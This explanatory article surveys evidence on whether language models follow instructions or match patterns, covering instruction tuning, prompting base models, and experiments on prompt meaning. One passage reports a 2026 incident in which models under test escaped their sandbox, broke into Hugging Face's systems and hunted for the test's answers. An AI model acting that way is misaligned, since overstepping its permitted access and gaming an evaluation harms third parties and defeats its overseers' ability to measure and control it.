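# Do large language models follow instructions or match patterns, and do examples and context guide them better?

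## What would it mean for a model to follow an instruction rather than match a pattern?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which its developers tune until it predicts well how passages from books, websites and computer code go on. Most people use it as a chatbot and give it instructions, such as to summarise a letter, fix some code or reply in French. Researchers and users disagree about whether the model then does what the instruction asks, or matches the prompt, the text a user gives it, to similar text from its training and produces whatever usually came after. People who hold the pattern-matching view often conclude that a few examples of the desired output and some background will steer a model better than commands.

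### From predicting text to answering requests

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes next-token prediction, in which the model receives a sequence of tokens from the training text and estimates which token is most likely to come next. After "The cat is on the", it might predict "mat". The training procedure compares the prediction with the actual next token, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over billions of steps. To write an answer, the trained model predicts one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A model trained only this way is called a base model.

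Nothing in that training marks a request as something to carry out. Given "Translate cat into German", a base model may continue with "Katze", but it may also continue with "Translate dog into German", because the text could just as well be the start of a list of exercises. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) describe this problem with GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI, in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*. When the prompt was "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence, the most common failure was a second French sentence. They attribute this to the model estimating how anyone might have continued the text, including writers the user didn't have in mind.

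Developers therefore train most base models further. In instruction tuning, they train the model on requests paired with good responses, so that the most likely continuation of a request becomes an answer to it. Many also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank several responses to the same prompt, and developers train a separate model to predict those rankings and use its scores to train the language model further. There is separate evidence on how much of the ability to follow instructions this later training creates and how much it only brings out.

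A user can ask a model to do the same task in two ways. "Translate cat into German" is a zero-shot prompt, an instruction without examples. "dog → Hund, house → Haus, bread → Brot, cat →" is a few-shot prompt. It never mentions German or translation, so the model has to infer the task from the three solved examples. The expected output for both is "Katze", and neither prompt changes the model's weights. Researchers use the term "in-context learning" for a change in behaviour that comes from the prompt alone. The context is everything the model reads before it answers, including instructions, examples, documents and earlier turns of a conversation.

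### Three claims under one name

"Models only match patterns" can mean at least three things, and evidence about one of them often leaves the others untouched.

In the statistical version of the pattern-matching claim, everything a model does comes from regularities it learned in training. This is true, but it would be equally true of a model that carried out every instruction perfectly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* uses the term "Redescription Fallacy" for inferring that a model can't have some ability because its operations are only next-token predictions. The inference also needs evidence that a system of this kind can't have that ability. A piano, for example, is a set of hammers striking strings, and it still produces harmony. Grzankowski (2024) similarly argues in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that the phrase "just next token predictors" leaves out what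 needs explaining, because users would not be satisfied with just any next token.

The surface version says that models react to cues such as the shape of a sentence or a familiar phrase, and not to meaning. This is a more substantive claim because it could be false, and there is real evidence for it. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, asked a model "Where is Paris located?" and got "France". They got the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which keeps the order of the parts of speech but means nothing. A person might also guess "France" if pressed, so this example proves little by itself. For a more controlled test, the researchers trained OLMo-2 models on artificial sentences in which each subject area had its own grammatical template. Their largest instruction-tuned model completed facts correctly 94% of the time in the familiar wording,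 93% when antonyms changed the meaning of the sentence, and only 40% when the same facts appeared in another subject's template. Yet accuracy fell to 13% when random words filled the familiar template, which is hard to explain if the model looks at grammar alone. The researchers also planted the correlation between subject and template themselves, so the result shows what models can learn from lopsided data, but not how often they learn it.

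*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 30 well-known riddles and on altered versions with the trick removed. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is the horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to solve. The models averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions, while a hundred people averaged 50.5% and 80.5%. The better a model could recite a riddle from memory, the more likely it was to solve the original and fail the altered version. This is pattern matching, because the input resembles earlier text and the output suits that text better than the question. But the models ran without extended reasoning, the mode in which a model works through intermediate steps before answering,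 and one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, switched to the literal reading on most of the altered riddles. The claim that models match surface patterns is therefore too strong if it covers every model and every prompt, but how often they do so is still an open question.

Nor does the label separate models from people as neatly as its users suppose. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave everyday problems to 142 people and 46 models. If Chicago is north of Ali and Ali turns around, Chicago is still north of Ali. People got this right more often for a city than for a painting, although the logic is the same, and the models stumbled in similar places. Studdiford and Lupyan then disturbed individual neurons inside models and found that the ones sensitive to specific content did most to produce the human-like answers. They conclude that everyday reasoning in both cases leans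 heavily on pattern matching. (The most accurate models, which beat the human average of 71% by a wide margin, resembled people less.)

Finally, in the selection version, a prompt only picks out a task that the model already learned in training. Reynolds and McDonell proposed this to explain few-shot prompts, against the usual reading that GPT-3 learned from the examples. They scored French-to-English translations with BLEU, a measure of overlap with human reference translations. With a prompt in the style of GPT-3's developers, the larger of two models scored 18.7 with no examples and 27.9 with ten. When they instead labelled the lines "French:" and "English:", it scored 33.3 with no examples and 33.4 with ten. Since the examples added only 0.1 points once the format made the task clear, they are unlikely to have taught the model French.

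That result covers one task on one family of models, and the details are less clear-cut. On the smaller model, the labelled prompt without examples scored slightly lower than the original-style prompt with ten examples. GPT-3's developers had also reported 38.3 for the larger model with 64 examples, a condition that Reynolds and McDonell could not rerun. Later researchers mostly take a mixed view. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025), for instance, describes few-shot prompting as an interplay between recognising a known task and learning from the examples.

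Even if the selection version were right, it would not obviously rule out instruction following. A bilingual person who follows the instruction "translate cat into German" also uses an ability acquired years before. The model followed the instruction if the instruction's meaning led it to select the task. If a particular phrase triggered the selection instead, the selection version is the same as the surface version. The selection version makes a distinctive prediction only for instructions that match no task the model has already learned, because there should then be nothing to select.

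### Acting in accordance with a rule and following it

An older philosophical dispute about rules underlies this one. Ludwig Wittgenstein used "rule" broadly enough to cover requests and orders, according to the entry *rule following* at PhilPapers, an index of philosophical writing. An action accords with a rule if it fits the rule. A person follows the rule only if their grasp of it also helps to produce and explain the action. Suppose someone who knows no German hears "translate cat into German" and happens to read "Katze" aloud from a tin of pet food. The utterance accords with the instruction, but the person hasn't followed it, because their grasp of the instruction didn't help to produce the utterance.

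It seems that a longer record of behaviour should tell the two apart. Saul Kripke, in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, argued that it cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out the argument in steps. Imagine a person who has never added numbers as large as 57 and who now answers "125" to 68 + 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant another function, "quus":

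x quus y = x + y, if both numbers are below 57; otherwise 5.

Every sum the person has ever done fits both plus and quus, so the record does not show that "125" continues the old practice and "5" breaks with it. Consulting an inner instruction does not help, since the sceptic can reinterpret that too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* traces this thought to a paradox in Wittgenstein, that any action can be made to accord with a rule. Kripke argues that a disposition to give the sum when asked does not settle which function the person means either, for two reasons. First, people have no disposition to add numbers too long to take in, so the sceptic can define quus to differ from plus only beyond that limit. Second, a rule concerns what someone ought to do and would justify their answer, while a disposition concerns only what they will do.

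Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, extend the argument to language models, with training data and test sets in place of the finite record. The argument holds for instructions as well as sums. If a model translates a thousand test words into German, its output fits both the rule "translate into German" and the rule "translate into German, except for words rarer than these, and repeat those unchanged". Testing more words rules out more of these alternatives, but never all of them.

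A model's failures seem to be more informative than its successes. Barman and colleagues report that models which add almost perfectly within the number lengths of their training collapse on longer numbers, although the rule for adding has not changed. They argue that a system that had learned the rule should at worst degrade gradually. Human errors complicate this argument. Studdiford and Lupyan cite experiments in which people who could state the rule for even numbers often took 798 for odd. Behaviour alone therefore does not reveal whether a system has grasped a rule, since one that has can still misapply it, and one that responds to specific content could in principle give perfectly rule-like answers.

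Some philosophers, including Kripke in his own solution, hold that a continuation counts as correct because it survives correction by a community. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) applies this to machines, arguing that a program can reproduce the regularities of arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because following a rule involves a practice in which others evaluate, correct and justify what one does. Barman and colleagues also point out that speakers are held to the standards of a living practice, while a model under test is compared with a fixed list of judgements. Users do correct chatbots, but an experiment could not decide whether that amounts to the right sort of practice. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) makes a similar argument about artificial agents that develop their own signals. Whether they follow a rule or merely accord with it depends,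 it argues, on one's philosophical commitments, and the observed facts are the same either way.

So behaviour may never show that a model follows instructions in the full philosophical sense. But Kripke's sceptical argument also applies to people, so it gives no special reason to deny that machines can follow instructions. Experiments can still test one part of the philosophical definition, that the instruction helps to produce the action. If it does, changing the instruction should change the action in matching ways.

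### Four tests that behaviour can settle

As a working definition, then, a model follows instructions to the extent that its behaviour changes with their meaning, including when an instruction is new or opposes the model's default (what it does without the instruction). Four tests make this definition concrete.

| Test | Prompt | Output if the model follows the instruction | Output that suggests a pattern match |
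|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning: does the output change when the meaning changes? | "Translate cat into French" in place of "into German" | chat | Katze |
| Wording: does the output stay the same when only the wording changes? | "What is the German word for a cat?" | Katze | Anything else |
| Default: does the model comply against its default? | "Translate cat into German, without a capital letter" | katze | Katze |
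| Context: does the model comply when the surrounding text shows something else? | "dog → chien, house → maison, bread → pain. Translate cat into German" | Katze | chat |

A model can pass the meaning test just by reacting to keywords, because replacing "German" with "French" changes a conspicuous word. A stricter test changes the meaning but keeps the same words, as in "translate cat, not dog" and "translate dog, not cat". The wording test helps detect models that react to every change, which would often pass the meaning test by accident. Shaib and colleagues combined the two ideas in one design, using synonyms and paraphrases that preserve a question's meaning and antonyms and random words that break it.

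When a model would have done what an instruction asks anyway, its compliance is weak evidence that it followed the instruction. A better test is to ask it to write German nouns in lower case. Almost every "Katze" in the training text is capitalized, as German spelling requires, so a lower-case "katze" would be hard to explain without the instruction. The tester first has to measure the model's default by running the prompt without the instruction.

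In the context test, the training objective favors continuing the pattern over following the instruction. Reynolds and McDonell note that a text that has repeated one function many times is unlikely to continue with anything but another repetition, so three French pairs make "chat" a natural prediction. The pairs also make "chat" a defensible guess about what the user wants, so a careful tester states explicitly that the instruction overrides the examples.

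All four tests require a task that the model can do. A model that knew no German would fail them, and we would learn nothing about how it handles instructions. Following instructions is also separate from general capability, since systems of late 2026 prove open theorems and still miss instructions. Results will be rates, and a model may do well on one test and badly on another. No result could bear on the statistical version of the pattern-matching claim. The meaning and wording tests bear most directly on the surface version, and all four bear on the selection version when the model is unlikely to have seen the instruction before.

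### The letter of an instruction and its purpose

The tests need an agreed standard of success, and sometimes there is none. Someone might ask for the German for "cat" to caption a photograph of a tomcat. "Katze" answers the request as worded, but "Kater", the word for a male cat, would suit the caption better, and the model may have had no way of knowing about the photograph.

A case from 2026 shows how much following an instruction can differ from doing what the person who gave it intended. *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios, 2026) reported OpenAI's disclosure that July that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, a sealed test environment, and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test measured skill at breaking into software, and the models had gone looking for its answers. In *No, OpenAI's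 models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face* (Live Science), several outside experts said the models had pursued the task they were given. Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity at Loughborough University, compared them to a dog told to fetch a ball while the garden gate is open. If the easiest ball to get is in the park, the dog goes to the park.

One can also read the same events as a plain failure to follow instructions. Stealing the answers defeats the purpose of a skill test, and anyone who sets a security exercise assumes that other companies' systems are off limits. However, when the task is to break into systems, a model may have little indication of where its permission ends. People who agree on what the models did can still disagree about whether success meant satisfying the task's wording or its purpose, so a log of the models' actions will not settle the question.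 An experimenter can avoid the problem by choosing instructions where satisfying the wording also serves the purpose, such as most requests for the German word for "cat", or by deciding before the test which of the two will count.

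## Where does the ability to follow instructions come from?

In 2020, the most reliable way to steer a language model was to show it examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3 and tested it with an instruction alone, with one example, and with as many examples as fitted into the prompt, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with more. The paper left open whether the model learned new tasks from the examples or recognised tasks it had seen in training. Reynolds and McDonell say examples worked so well because ordinary writing often repeats one operation on different inputs.

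### From examples to instructions

A year later, researchers began to train models on instructions directly. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) trained a Google base model with 137 billion weights on 62 existing datasets, rewritten as requests such as "Please translate this sentence to French". They sorted the datasets into twelve types of task and tested the model only on types left out of its training, so practice on the same kind of task could not explain a high score. The resulting model, FLAN, beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither was given examples. Training on more types of task generally improved results on new ones. But the training helped only large models, and it made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) used a similar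 method to train T0, which often outperformed models many times its size.

OpenAI then moved from research datasets to requests its customers had typed. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with good responses written by contractors. They then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback, collecting rankings for 33,000 prompts and running the reinforcement learning on 31,000.

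Human evaluators preferred the result, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 85% of the time, and still 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. InstructGPT could summarise computer code and sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, although its training contained very few such requests. Ouyang and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had generalised the notion of following instructions. But GPT-3 may already have had most of the ability, and the training may only have brought it out.

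### What models learned from task definitions

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tested whether models use the meaning of the instructions in their training data. They trained T5, a Google model with 770 million weights, on 756 tasks and tested it on 119 others. Each task had a written definition and solved examples.

Kung and Peng first removed the meaning from the task definitions. One task presents a story with two possible middle sentences and asks which one makes the story incoherent. Its simplified definition was just "Label: 1. Label: 2." For tasks that call for free text, they deleted the definition. Models trained and tested this way scored almost as well as models with the full definitions. Kung and Peng then restored the definitions and trained models on examples with wrong answers in the right format. These models scored almost the same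 as models trained on correct examples when there were up to 50 training items per task, and slightly worse when there were 200 or more.

To find out where the gains came from, they compared the models with a baseline that guesses at random among the permitted labels of a classification task, which scored 42.6%. The untuned T5 scored 12.78%, and after training on a single item per task it scored 43%. (The "30%" in the paper's abstract is this gain, not the untuned model's score.) With the same training, the share of answers that were permitted labels rose from 27% to 97%. A model that had learned only which answers are allowed would therefore show nearly all of this improvement. With 200 items per task the score reached 52%, so longer training did more than teach the model which answers are allowed.

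T0 had a related problem in that only about 65% of its answers were permitted labels. When Kung and Peng forced it to choose one, its classification score rose from 34.0% to 51.3%. It seems T0 could often pick out the right answer but didn't write it in the required form.

Each of these experiments removed one description of the task but left another in place, so it is easy to read too much into the results. The models with stripped definitions still had two correct examples in the prompt, from which they could infer the task. Wei and colleagues had trained a version of FLAN on bare inputs and outputs, then tested it with instructions but no examples from which to infer the task. It did substantially worse than the version trained on instructions. So models seem able to do without the meaning of a definition when something else in the prompt identifies the task, but not when the instruction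 is the only clue.

The guessing comparison also applies only to classification, since nobody can guess a summary from a list of labels. The models were small and old by current standards. None had more than 7 billion weights or had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Kung and Peng got a different result with Alpaca, a 7-billion-weight model trained on 52,000 varied instructions. Simplifying the definition at test time lowered its classification score by 3.4 points, but on free-text tasks its score for overlap with reference answers fell from 44.4 to 34.8.

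### Training without instructions

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, removed the instructions altogether. Ordinary instruction tuning adjusts the weights to increase

p(response | instruction),

the probability of a good response given its instruction. They took LIMA, a carefully selected set of 1,030 such pairs, blanked out every instruction, and trained the model to increase only p(response). The model could learn what good answers look like, but not which request each one answered. An AI judge then compared its answers to new instructions with those of a model tuned on the complete pairs, where a win rate of 50% would mean equal quality. Llama-2-7B, a base model from Meta, won 2.4% of the comparisons before any tuning and 43.3% after training on responses alone.

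Some of the responses began by restating the question, which could have revealed the pairing. Hewitt and colleagues rewrote these responses, which made up less than a tenth of the total, and the win rate for a second model, OLMo-7B, hardly changed.

They explain the result with a property of the base models. Given an instruction, Llama-2 assigned a higher probability to the right response than to a response to some other instruction 80.4% of the time, slightly more often than the instruction-tuned version (77.4%). So the base model already associated instructions with fitting responses, but it didn't produce them because other continuations, such as a further question, were even more probable. Training on responses makes answer-like text more probable in general, and the existing association makes the fitting answer more probable than other answers.

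Perhaps, then, a model only needs to learn what good answers look like. To test this, Hewitt and colleagues trained models on a single narrow task, where the responses look wrong for almost any other request. The win rates against instruction-tuned models were:

| Training data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
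| Grade-school maths problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Requests for Python code | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only on 571 poems explained in plain prose how the US states got their names. The model trained on maths problems also answered most general requests in ordinary text, but it tended to end with four hash signs and a number, as the solutions in its training data do. Only the model trained on chess games answered nearly everything with a chess game.

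Finally, they did no training at all. They wrote a short program that gives every token a score at each step of the response, according to three rules:

1. The token that ends the response gets 15 × (length so far) / 250, so stopping becomes steadily more likely.
2. Fifteen tokens get a fixed score. For example, "<" gets −4, "I" gets −5 and "should" gets −6, while line breaks, list markers and the exclamation mark get +1.
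3. Every token that the response already contains gets −1.5.

The program adds up each token's scores and converts the totals into probabilities, p_rules, which are proportional to e raised to the total. It then multiplies these with the base model's probabilities:

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) × p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

Here w is a candidate for the next token, x is the text so far, and Z(x) is the sum of the products over all tokens, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A token can become the most likely only if neither factor in its product is too small. Suppose the base model gives "I" a probability of 50% and "The" 10%. The score of −5 multiplies the 50% for "I" by e⁻⁵, or about 1/148, so "The" becomes roughly 30 times as likely as "I".

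With these rules, Llama-2 won 24.4% of comparisons, about as many as after training on maths problems. Without the first rule it won 10.4%, without the second 16.3%, and without the third 14.3%. In a blog post also called *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt explains that the rules correct base models' tendencies to run on long after they should stop, to copy the prompt's formatting or fall back on phrases like "I don't know", and to follow a reasonable first sentence with variations of it. Hewitt doubts that training on a single task teaches the same rules. But none of the three rules depends on what the instruction asks for, so any fit between request and answer must come from the base model.

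### Does tuning add style or reveal a link?

The LIMA paper (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, the initial training to predict text, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with users. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) supported this hypothesis in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* by comparing tuned models with their base models. They had a tuned Llama-2 answer 1,000 requests and checked, at each position, what the base model would have written next. The tuned model's token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens that differed most were words such as "Hello", "However" and "Remember", so they concluded that tuning mostly teaches the style of an assistant.

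That conclusion has problems. At every position, the base model was continuing text that the tuned model had begun, and a good beginning is much of what a base model lacks. The words that shifted also included ones like "sorry" and "cannot", which affect whether a model refuses a request, not just its style. Hewitt and colleagues add that even a small number of changes may not be simple. A weak chess engine might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but the other 5% could still be very hard to find.

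The experiment with poems also suggests that models don't follow instructions because tuning taught them to write like an assistant. If they did, training on poems should not have helped. It is more plausible that pretraining already links instructions to fitting responses, and that many different changes to the model can lead it to use that link.

This supports the selection version of the pattern-matching claim, at least for familiar kinds of request. It doesn't establish the surface version, or that base models understand what an instruction means. Ranking the right response above a random one is an easy test, because a request for a tiramisu recipe and its answer share the word "tiramisu".

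Part of the link may also come from instruction data in the pretraining data. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that nobody can rule out that newer base models such as Llama and Mistral were trained on other models' outputs. Hewitt and colleagues got similar results with OLMo, whose developers had not intentionally included instruction data, so this is less of a concern for their experiments than for work on later models.

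### Prompting a base model to act as an assistant

If a base model already has the ability to follow instructions, a good prompt might bring it out without further training. Lin and colleagues built such a prompt, URIAL, from a general description of a helpful assistant and three sample questions with carefully styled answers, about 1,000 tokens in all. On their own set of 1,000 requests, with AI judges scoring from 1 to 5, the base model Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, while its official instruction-tuned version averaged 4.44. The base model Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 with a plain template and 4.33 with URIAL, slightly below its tuned version's 4.47.

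Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, repeated the comparison on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations scored out of 10, and URIAL did less well. With URIAL, the base version of GPT-4 scored 7.96 on the first turn and 5.04 on the second, against 8.96 and 9.03 for the tuned GPT-4. Most other models also had a moderate gap on the first turn and a larger one on the second. Two-turn examples in the prompt partly closed the second-turn gap. Adding more examples raised scores until they levelled off after 10 to 30 examples.

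Some of URIAL's success also came from the way Lin and colleagues generated text, rather than from the prompt. They always took the most probable token and penalised repetition, much as Hewitt's third rule does. With those settings, Mistral-7B scored 6.61 on the first turn with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL.

Zhao and colleagues then tested the parts of the prompt separately. Removing the written rules made no clear difference, whereas first-turn scores rose with each example. For base models, this gives some support to the advice that examples steer better than commands. However, the examples did not have to pair questions with answers. Mistral-7B scored 6.94 when the prompt contained only the three answers and 6.99 when it also contained the questions. When answers from unrelated categories replaced the right ones, the score dropped to 4.13, well below the score without examples. Much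 as with training on responses alone, the model needs examples of what an answer looks like, but can mostly infer which answer belongs to which question.

Models may even need instruction tuning to make use of a handful of examples. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (2026), the base version of Llama-3.1-8B sorted bank customers' messages into categories at close to chance level when given only one to five examples. It improved somewhat between 50 and 70 examples per category, but the instruction-tuned version still did far better with the same prompts.

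### Measuring what tuning adds

The argument about whether tuning is superficial suffers from vague terms, and Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a way to measure it. They ask how much information someone has to add to a model before it reaches a given score. Formally, the complexity of a task T at score δ, given a model with weights θ, is

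C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T.

The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. If a very short program is enough, the model already had nearly everything it needed.

One of their tests was IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a computer can check, such as a word limit. With random weights, they could get the model Olmo3-7B to score at most 26.6%. After pretraining they could get 68.5%, but only with a program of about 3 megabytes. After the developers trained the model further, making the program longer than about a kilobyte made little difference to the score. On this account, pretraining makes a good score possible, and later training reduces the size of the program needed to reach it.

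Vergara-Browne and colleagues' results for a smaller model, SmolLM3, suggest that tuning can do more than bring out what a model learned in pretraining. Their best IFEval score was 49.6% with the pretrained model and 70.5% with the tuned one. A better program might close the gap, since their method can't prove that it found the shortest one. The developers had also trained both tuned models on IFEval-style data. Still, nobody has shown how to replace the training behind those 21 points with a small addition to the base model. Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis make a similar point. *Represented but misread* (2026) cites the finding that performance keeps improving with more tuning data, which is hard to explain if tuning only teaches a format that a model could learn once. Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer that a very high score may require more information than a decent one.

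### What reinforcement learning adds

The debate has since moved to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts many problems and a program checks its answers. The evidence comes mainly from mathematics and programming, so it applies to instruction following only by analogy. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that the base model could already produce the lines of reasoning found in the trained model. Training made good lines of reasoning more frequent, but it often narrowed the range of problems the model could solve given many attempts.

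In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the token choices responsible for the gains from reinforcement learning. The training had raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a small base model, from 10.0% to 19.3% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They let the base model write the solutions and inserted the trained model's token only where the two models' top choices differed, at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model start with "Alright", with no other change, recovered 35%. But fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce the benefit of the later choices. The changes were few, but they depended on the solution so far, unlike Hewitt's three rules, which were simple enough to write by hand.

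Reinforcement learning on its own has an obvious limit, which Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, spell out. A common method compares each attempt with the average of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / spread of the rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail, because every reward is zero and so every advantage is too. Cai and colleagues therefore picked about 20 problems per round near the limit of what a model could solve, trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to them, and then continued with reinforcement learning. On average across five models, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts was 9.8 points higher after three rounds than for the base models. With plain reinforcement learning, it was 0.5 points lower. Later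 training can therefore take a model beyond what it could do after pretraining, although here that required a small amount of outside teaching.

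## Does the meaning of an instruction change what a model does?

Before instruction tuning, language models failed even instructions that a schoolchild could carry out. In *The Turking Test*, Efrat and Levy (2020) gave GPT-2, an OpenAI base model with 1.5 billion weights, written tasks that researchers usually give to paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, such as writing questions about a Wikipedia paragraph. The judges accepted a good answer even if GPT-2 rambled on after it, but only 0.2% to 4.2% of the outputs passed, depending on the task.

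Efrat and Levy then made the instructions simpler. GPT-2 listed all the nouns in a sentence correctly 9% of the time, and 3.5% of the time when the instruction added a condition, such as nouns that start with a vowel. When asked to write a word from a given position in a sentence, such as the fourth, GPT-2 got 2% right, while a program that always wrote "the" would have got 6.4%. In 46% of its outputs on this task, GPT-2 just repeated the sentence or the instruction. It also did poorly with prohibitions. One set of instructions ruled out "why" questions and some "how" questions, but 49% of the outputs contained at least one forbidden question.

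Efrat and Levy suspected that a larger model, or one trained on instructions, might do better. GPT-2 may also have lacked the ability to do these tasks. A more informative test is to take a task that a model does well, change what the instruction means, and check whether the model still does the old task.

### Good scores with bad instructions

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, ran this kind of test on entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote more than 30 templates, which are fixed pieces of text that surround the two sentences, and combined them with 13 sets of answer words, such as "yes" and "no". The templates were of five types:

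| Type | Example, with A and B for the two sentences | What the text asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Instructive | A. Are we justified in saying that "B"? | Whether B follows from A |
| Moderately misleading | A. Can that be paraphrased as "B"? | Whether A and B mean the same |
| Extremely misleading | A. Is this a sports news? B | Whether A is about sport |
| Irrelevant | A. If bonito flakes boil more than a few seconds the stock becomes too strong. "B"? | Nothing |
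| Null | A. B | Nothing |

The models ranged from ALBERT, with 235 million weights, to the far larger GPT-3, and included the instruction-tuned T0. Most were trained on between 4 and 256 solved examples, which changed their weights, while GPT-3 saw its examples in the prompt. A person should need fewer examples with a clear instruction than with a remark about fish stock, but the models learned equally fast from both, however many examples they got. Misleading templates slowed most models down, but some models did worse with the moderately misleading ones and others with the extreme ones. GPT-3 did about as well with either kind as with proper instructions. Nearly every model did much worse with null templates, so the models were not ignoring the added text altogether.

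The results with examples are weaker evidence than they look, because every example was labeled with the correct answer for entailment, whatever the template asked. A model could therefore work out the task from the answers and ignore the instruction. Kung and Peng's models also managed without meaningful definitions when they had examples.

The results without examples are harder to dismiss. Only the T0 models did clearly better than guessing. T0++, the version trained on the most datasets, scored 78% when the question in the template was whether we are justified in saying B, and also 78% when it was "Is that grammatically correct?" All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that checked the grammar would have said yes every time and scored 52.7%. With a remark about how annoying inflections are, T0++ still scored 72%. Yet it was also the only model that did significantly better, on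 average, with instructive templates than with each of the other four types. Broader instruction tuning seems to have made it more sensitive to what a prompt means, though some bad prompts still worked as well as good ones.

### The choice of answer words

Webson and Pavlick also kept the template and changed the answer words. After 32 training items, ALBERT's median accuracy was 22.2 points higher when "yes" stood for "B follows" and "no" for "B doesn't follow" than when the two words were swapped. Models also learned slowly when the answers were arbitrary words such as "cat" and "dog". Both results suggest the models respond to what the answer words mean. But the models learned much more slowly with "agree" and "disagree" than with "yes" and "no", although both pairs suit the question. That gap closed only at 256 training items.

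Overall, the answer words mattered much more than the templates. T0 learned faster with a template that asked whether the paragraph starts with "the" and the answers "yes" and "no" than with a template that asked the right question and the answers "cat" and "dog". Webson and Pavlick contrast this with an experiment in which adults learned an arbitrary pairing of shapes with larger and smaller quantities. The adults reached 60% accuracy within 18 trials without verbal instruction, while many models with arbitrary answer words struggled to reach 60% after 64 examples. The comparison is loose because seeing which of two quantities is larger is easier than judging entailment.

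### What people do with the same prompts

Webson and Pavlick had assumed that people would do badly with irrelevant and misleading prompts, but hadn't tested this. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested it with 194 items, each a pair of sentences inside a template. They collected 597 responses on Mechanical Turk and discarded 93 from people who answered too quickly. Each person saw one test item before anything else, so nobody could infer the task from earlier items. The researchers gave the same items to T0++, Flan-T5 (another instruction-tuned model, whose training included entailment), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

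In the 2021 test, the stated task and entailment had the same answer for many pairs of sentences. For the new misleading items, the researchers hand-picked pairs whose two answers always differed. In one item, a passage explains that a male rabbit is a buck and a female rabbit is a doe. The prompt asks whether the passage has lots of words in common with the sentence "A female rabbit is called a buck". A reader who compares the words should answer "yes", because every word of the sentence also appears in the passage, while one who judges whether the sentence follows should answer "no", because the passage contradicts it. A single answer therefore shows which task the reader did, unless they slipped or guessed.

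The table shows the share of answers that were correct for entailment with one irrelevant and one misleading template. With the misleading template, a low score means the person or model followed the instruction.

| | Irrelevant: a remark about inflections in Middle English | Misleading: "Does the above have the same meaning as B?" |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.79 | 0 |
| T0++ | 0.83 | 1 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.83 | 0.6 |
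| GPT-3.5 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4 | 0.75 | 1 |

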